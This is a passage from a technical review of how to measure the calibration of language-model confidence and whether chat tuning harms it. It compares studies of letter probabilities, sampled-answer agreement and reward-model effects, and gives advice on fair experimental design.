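*Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) computes calibration error without fixed bins, using a method called CORP. CORP replaces the confidences with the best-fitting values that never decrease as the original confidence rises. The resulting drop in the Brier score is the calibration error, and the difference between the new score and the constant forecast's higher score is the resolution.

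For the five answers in the first section, the verdicts in order of confidence are wrong, right, right, wrong, right. The best-fitting values are 0, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 1. Replacing the stated confidences with these values lowers the Brier score from 0.2255 to 0.1333, so the calibration error is 0.092. The constant forecast scores 0.24, so the resolution is 0.107. Apart from rounding, the parts add up to the original score (0.092 − 0.107 + 0.240 = 0.225). But the values are fitted to the same verdicts they are scored on, which makes both the calibration error and the resolution look too large in a small sample.

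### What to report

No single number covers calibration, discrimination and sampling error. A study of a chat model should report:

- the number of questions, the accuracy and the average confidence, which shows whether the model is overconfident overall;
- a reliability diagram with the number of answers in each bin;
- the ECE, the number and type of bins, and the range that a calibrated model would get by chance;
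- the corrected squared error with an interval, especially if the claim is that a model is well calibrated;
- the Brier score next to $a(1-a)$, with its calibration error and resolution;
- the AUROC.

Some recent studies already do much of this. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy, Brier score, ECE and AUROC together. *ConfidenceBench* adds the signed difference between confidence and accuracy, along with diagrams that use a smooth curve instead of bins.

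ECE is still worth including. It is in the same units as confidence, so an ECE of 0.05 means an average gap of five percentage points, whereas a squared error of 0.0025 is harder to interpret. Most earlier studies report ECE, so it also allows comparison with them if the bins and test size are similar. Its sampling bias matters mainly for small tests and small errors. On the full MMLU test with ten bins, noise adds less than 0.01 to the ECE of a calibrated model and almost nothing to that of a model whose true ECE is 0.10.

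## What studies find about chat models, by the probability they scored

Some researchers still claim that tuning a model for chat hurts its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense wrote in September 2026 that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tests and that tuning hurts calibration even when accuracy improves, citing OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. Studies published since that report cover many more models, but they score different probabilities, and one of them concludes that earlier work may have overestimated the harm.

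### The GPT-4 result

OpenAI published two reliability diagrams for GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU, one for the pre-trained model and one for the model after post-training. The second is labelled "ppo", for proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm. ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training. The confidence was the model's probability for an option letter, and every question contributed all four letters to the bins.

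The 0.074 therefore comes from all-options scoring. In the earlier example of an overconfident model on a four-option test, all-options scoring halved the ECE. If GPT-4 spread its remaining probability in the same way, the ECE for its chosen answers would have been about 0.15. This estimate is rough because the ratio between the two ECEs depends on the model.

Both diagrams use the same target, so a change of scoring can't explain the increase, but a change of prompt could explain part of it. The caption omits the prompt, the number of questions, whether the tuned model answered inside a chat template, and whether the letter probabilities were normalised. The diagrams show a clear difference before and after tuning, but only for one model on one test.

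*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, published the same month, was more hopeful. It compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and suggested that calibration may improve with scale, though two models are too few to test that.

### Fourteen chat models that were overconfident but informative

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. The prompt had no solved examples and asked for a letter followed by a period. Two wordings of the prompt gave similar results.

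Plaut and colleagues had each model write its reply by always taking the most probable token. They then searched the text for the first "A.", "B." and so on, then for a bare letter or the text of an option. They used the raw probability of the token at that position as the model's confidence. If the search failed, they marked the reply wrong and set its confidence to zero. This can make a model look better calibrated than it is, but it applied to only 0.3% of the replies.

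Most of the models were clearly overconfident. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and ECE, computed with ten equal-sized bins, was −0.21, which Plaut and colleagues describe as no correlation. But with only 14 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so more accurate models could still have a fairly strong tendency toward lower ECE.

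The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, with an interval from about 0.53 to 0.94. These are some of the averages, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3 | 69.4 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3 | 75.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6 | 85.5 |

Plaut and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each dataset before averaging, so a model couldn't raise its AUROC by being more confident on the easier datasets. Accuracy still leaves a lot of the variation in AUROC unexplained. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but their AUROCs differ by 16 points.

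The paper gives an example of a probability that is miscalibrated but informative. A model always gives its right answers a confidence of 0.9 and its wrong answers 0.8. If it is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, which is very poor, but its AUROC is a perfect 1 because every right answer gets a higher confidence than every wrong one. Anyone who had seen a few graded answers could correct the scale by replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.8 with 0, and would then know which answers to trust.

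Plaut and colleagues let models abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold. A right answer scored 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −2. If a model's confidence $p$ is calibrated, the expected score from answering is $p - 2(1-p)$, so the model should answer when $p$ is above two thirds. An overconfident model would answer too often at that threshold, so the researchers chose each model's threshold using 20 graded questions. Per 100 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0, Llama 3 70B's from 35.2 to 46.5, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. The gains of the weakest models mean less, since any model can score zero by never answering. Mistral 7B's score rose from −29.4 to −1.5, which is still below zero.

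The journal version, by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusions. These results don't show how tuning affected calibration, because all the models were chat models. The 2024 version combines its own results with Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that base models were well calibrated, and concludes that tuning degrades calibration. However, the earlier finding came from different models and prompts.

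### Letter probabilities that collapse onto one option

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, by Müller and colleagues, includes base models. It tested letter probabilities in 20 open-weight models and, in a separate experiment, used 685,000 responses from 12 models that wrote long answers.

The letter test extends OpenAI's analysis to four multiple-choice datasets with 25,316 questions. The researchers included three solved examples in the prompt, restricted the output to the four letters, and used the letter's normalised probability as the confidence. In most families, the tuned model had a higher ECE than its base version. Many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, whether or not that letter was right, but Mistral's tuned models were the exception.

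Müller and colleagues distinguish polarisation, in which a model gives nearly the same confidence on every question, from overconfidence. An overconfident model may give 0.9 where it should give 0.7 but still give lower values on harder questions. ECE can fail to distinguish the two because it mostly reflects accuracy when confidence is saturated.

Reinforcement learning can produce such a collapse even if the model's information about the question stays the same. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, option A has a 70% chance of being right and B has 30%. Pre-training favours probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. But if training rewards right answers, choosing A every time earns 0.70 on average, while choosing A in 70% of replies and B in the rest earns only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The usual method adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$. With penalty weight $\beta$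 and expected reward $r$, the best distribution is then

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of A rises from 0.70 to 0.99. The new probability is a good policy for choosing an answer but a poor forecast of whether that answer is right. This arithmetic doesn't prove that the effect caused the collapse in any particular model, and Müller and colleagues say that their results are observational.

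They also argue that no later correction can recover information from collapsed probabilities. That is true of exact ties, but not necessarily of values like 0.99 and 0.9999, which look alike on a reliability diagram but are about as far apart in log-odds as 0.50 and 0.99. Exact ties were common in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), where GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Even so, after the researchers transformed the raw probabilities and fitted them to graded answers, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 0.048 on every benchmark. The transformation lowered ECE by 28.2% on average across their models. These results show that saturated probabilities can sometimes be corrected enough to give a low ECE, but not that the tied answers have become distinguishable.

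#### Reasoning models

Among the reasoning models, the letter probabilities of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral AI's Magistral collapsed. Those of Qwen3's reasoning version and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed spread out, and these models were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. Müller and colleagues note that the results differ by provider and suspect that differences in training are the cause.

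The pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from only six reasoning models from four providers. Some of Mistral AI's models also showed the collapse while its ordinary tuned models did not. Magistral rarely finished reasoning within 4,096 tokens, so the researchers cut it off and added a sentence telling it to choose a letter.

A bigger problem is that the letter comes after the reasoning, which may already have determined the answer. According to the researchers, the gpt-oss models settled on one option early, while the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models compared several. The letter probabilities may therefore reflect how each model writes its reasoning, and they don't measure how often it would reach the same answer if it redid the reasoning.

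### Agreement among long answers

The experiment with 685,000 responses did test that. The 12 models were all tuned or reasoning models, because the base models couldn't handle the task. Each was given 250 questions from each of eight datasets and wrote ten replies to every prompt. Average reply length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA. For multiple-choice questions, every option had its own prompt, and the model reasoned about whether that option was correct.

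Müller and colleagues computed four confidence scores for each reply: a stated probability, P(True), a product of adjusted token probabilities, and an agreement score. The agreement score is the share of the other replies that reach the same verdict. If six of the other nine agree, the score is 6/9, or 0.67.

Only agreement among sampled answers was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high numbers, P(True) was close to 1 for many models, and the product of the token probabilities fell towards zero because the replies were so long.

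On multiple-choice questions, each confidence is scored on whether the verdict on a single option is right. Most options are easy to reject, which makes the "well calibrated" result easier to achieve. Suppose a model accepts the same option in all ten replies and rejects the other three, so its agreement is 100% on every verdict, and it picks the right option on 70% of questions. When it picks wrongly, two of its four verdicts are still right, so 85% of all verdicts are right and the ECE is 0.15. If only the chosen answer were scored, the ECE would be 0.30. This helps all four confidences equally, so it doesn't explain why agreement did best.

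The main comparison also uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting every non-empty bin equally. Bins with confidences of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and accuracies of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 would have a correlation of 1 despite severe overconfidence. The paper's diagrams and ECE comparison are better evidence. The paper's formula leaves out the reply being scored, but including it gives the paper's stated range of 0.1 to 1.0. When a verdict is equally likely to go either way, including the reply raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.55.

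Counting answers probably helped here because the models reasoned first, which could lead to different answers from one sample to the next. When a tuned model answers directly, counting doesn't repair its probabilities, because the share of samples giving each answer matches the probability of that answer's letter and is just as close to 0 or 1.

This also makes the result easier to reconcile with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 chat models had much larger errors on competition-level mathematics when they answered directly than when they reasoned.

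### The case that the harm was overestimated

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, start from a different idea of what a confidence is for. A user who asks a question wants a reply that is good for the task and doesn't care which of many wordings it uses. They therefore define a similarity score $S(y', y)$ between two replies and compare two quantities for a sampled reply $\hat y$:

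$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S(\hat y, y_j) \qquad \text{outcome} = S(\hat y, y^*)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are further samples from the model and $y^*$ is the reference answer. If $S$ is 1 for two replies with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the confidence is the answer frequency, the outcome is the usual verdict of correct or incorrect, and the calibration error is the ordinary ECE. The definition also covers tasks such as translation, where a reply can be partly right.

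Wang and Holmes tested Llama 3.1 70B before and after tuning on 1,000 questions from each of five datasets. They sampled ten replies per question, asking for a single line each time, and had GPT-4o mini rate the similarity of the replies. Tian and colleagues had earlier found that tuning raised the ECE of token-level probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2 on three of these datasets. Wang and Holmes found a much smaller increase, except on TruthfulQA, and concluded that previous work may have overestimated the effect of tuning.

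After tuning, the confidence was about as good or better for deciding which questions to skip, whereas in the token-level results it had consistently become worse. For another model, Gemma 2 27B, calibration often improved with tuning.

TruthfulQA was the only one of the three datasets on which tuning clearly improved the replies. ECE still rose there, so confidence must have risen by more than quality did. OpenAI's report shows a similar jump in accuracy on TruthfulQA after GPT-4's post-training. Questions built around common misconceptions may be a special case, in which tuning teaches a model to avoid familiar mistakes but also makes it too confident that it has avoided them.

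Using ten samples may make the harm look smaller than it is. Sampling noise raises the ECE of a model whose answers vary, but not that of a model that always gives the same answer. If tuning makes answers less varied, noise raises the base model's ECE more than the tuned model's, which shrinks the difference between them. Using one judge for both the confidence and the outcome could also make the harm look smaller, since a lenient judge raises both.

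### A disagreement about models or about measurements

Wang and Holmes used a different measure from Tian and colleagues and tested a newer model, Llama 3.1, so the smaller effect could be due to better tuning as well as a better measure.

Two studies of the same model could disagree about whether tuning harms calibration just because they score different probabilities. In a hypothetical case, a base model gives its leading answer a total probability of 0.70, with 0.50 on one wording and 0.20 on others, and the answer is right half the time. Tuning then teaches the model to use a single wording without changing how often it gives each answer. The probability of that wording (the sequence probability) rises from 0.50 to 0.70, so the ECE measured from it rises from 0 to 0.20. The ECE measured from the probability of the meaning stays at 0.20, because that probability is still 0.70.

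This explanation doesn't work for option letters, because normalising removes most of the effect of wording. Tests that score letters agree more closely with one another. Tuning raised ECE for GPT-4, for most of the model families tested by Müller and colleagues, and for all six pairs tested by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. In those six pairs, it raised average ECE by 13.1 points and average accuracy by 3.7, so if the tuned models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by at least 16.8 points.

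| Study | Confidence | What it had to predict | Prompt | Statistic | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Letter probability | Each option | Not given in the caption | ECE | Yes |
| Plaut and colleagues | Raw probability of the answer token | Chosen answer | No examples, two wordings | ECE, AUROC | No |
| Müller and colleagues, letters | Normalised letter probability | Chosen answer, in the detailed diagrams | Three examples | ECE, diagrams | Yes |
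| Müller and colleagues, long answers | Agreement among ten samples, and three others | One verdict or numerical answer | Reasoning first | Diagrams, correlation, ECE | No |
| Wang and Holmes | Similarity to ten samples | Quality of one reply | Single-line replies | ECE | Yes |

The studies therefore disagree partly because they used different measures. Müller and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, since P(True) and agreement gave opposite impressions of the same replies from the same models. But models also differ even on the same measure. Mistral's tuned models behaved differently from most others on the letter measure, and tuning often helped Gemma 2 27B on Wang and Holmes's measure.

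The claim that tuning ruins calibration is best supported for chat models that answer multiple-choice questions directly. But "ruins" is too strong for the more accurate of these models, because Plaut and colleagues found that the models' probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones. The evidence is mixed for free-text answers scored by meaning. None of these studies compares base and tuned models on long reasoned answers with a measure that suits both kinds of model.

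### Which kind of tuning does the harm

"Tuning" covers several kinds of training. The simplest, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, did little harm to calibration in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral models.

However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised tuning can significantly degrade calibration. It trained several models on two collections of instructions and tested them on a multilingual version of MMLU. One possible reason for the degradation is that tuning makes a model's internal representations of different prompts more alike, which leaves it less able to be both accurate and calibrated.

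The study also tested label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the correct token from a probability of 1 to slightly less and spreads the remainder over other tokens. This reduced calibration error for every combination of model and training data, with little loss of accuracy. The harm supervised tuning does to calibration can therefore depend on how the developer sets it up.

For reinforcement learning from human feedback, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) points to the reward model, the model that scores replies during training. The researchers found that reward models favoured replies with high stated confidence regardless of their quality, and that chat models stated higher confidence after this training than before it. Teaching the reward model to match confidence with quality lowered the ECE. These are the results for one model that answered directly, on three sets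 of questions:

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 0.868, 0.097, 0.177 | 0.583, 0.550, 0.559 |
| Corrected reward model | 0.796, 0.011, 0.116 | 0.506, 0.509, 0.530 |

The ECE fell on all three sets, but the AUROC also fell to little better than chance. In this setting, the model had learned to state confidence closer to its average accuracy, but its stated confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. With step-by-step reasoning, the correction lowered the ECE on all three sets and raised the AUROC on two. These results are for stated confidence and don't show what happened to the token probabilities.

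*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested image-and-text models on nine benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning, and found no consistent change in calibration. Developers often build such models from a language model already tuned for chat, so the "before" models may not be base models in the sense used here. Still, the result shows that further training doesn't always make calibration worse.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

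A comparison should start with a base model and a chat model built from it. Testing the versions in between is better still, since the stages of training may have different effects. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), for example, includes reliability diagrams on MMLU for Llama 3.1 8B and for versions of it after supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. All versions should run at the same numerical precision, answer the same questions, and be marked by the same grader.

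The prompt is harder to hold fixed, because wording that suits one kind of model can confuse another. Müller and colleagues measured the total probability on the option letters for four prompts:

| Model type | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Tuned | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Reasoning | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.002 |

The researchers chose Prompt 1 for all models. It first tells the model that it is a highly capable language model, then gives detailed instructions. Prompt 1 had the highest average, but base models did much better with Prompt 2, a plain list of questions that each end in "The correct answer is", so using Prompt 1 for all models put base models at a disadvantage. The base version of Gemma 3 27B never had a letter among its top 20 tokens with any of the four prompts, so the researchers left it out of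 the letter test.

It is best to compare the models twice, once with the same prompt for all of them and once with the prompt that suits each model best, chosen on separate questions. If tuning raises the ECE in both comparisons, the prompt is unlikely to be the cause. The chat template could also affect the result, so a full design tests the base model and the chat model each with and without it.

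The confidence must also measure the same thing for both models. If only one model reasons before giving its answer letter, the letter probabilities aren't comparable, so both should reason or neither should. When the confidence is the share of samples that give an answer, both models need the same temperature and the same number of samples, with enough samples that noise doesn't raise the base model's ECE more than the chat model's.

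Studies can't hold accuracy fixed when they compare a model before and after tuning, because tuning is partly meant to change it. Wang and Holmes looked more closely at Gemma 2 27B on two datasets and found that its replies seemed to vary about as much after tuning as before, but were generally better. If accuracy rises, the ECE of a consistently overconfident model falls even if its confidence stays the same. Reporting accuracy and average confidence for both versions would show whether tuning changed how often the model is right, how confident it is, or both.
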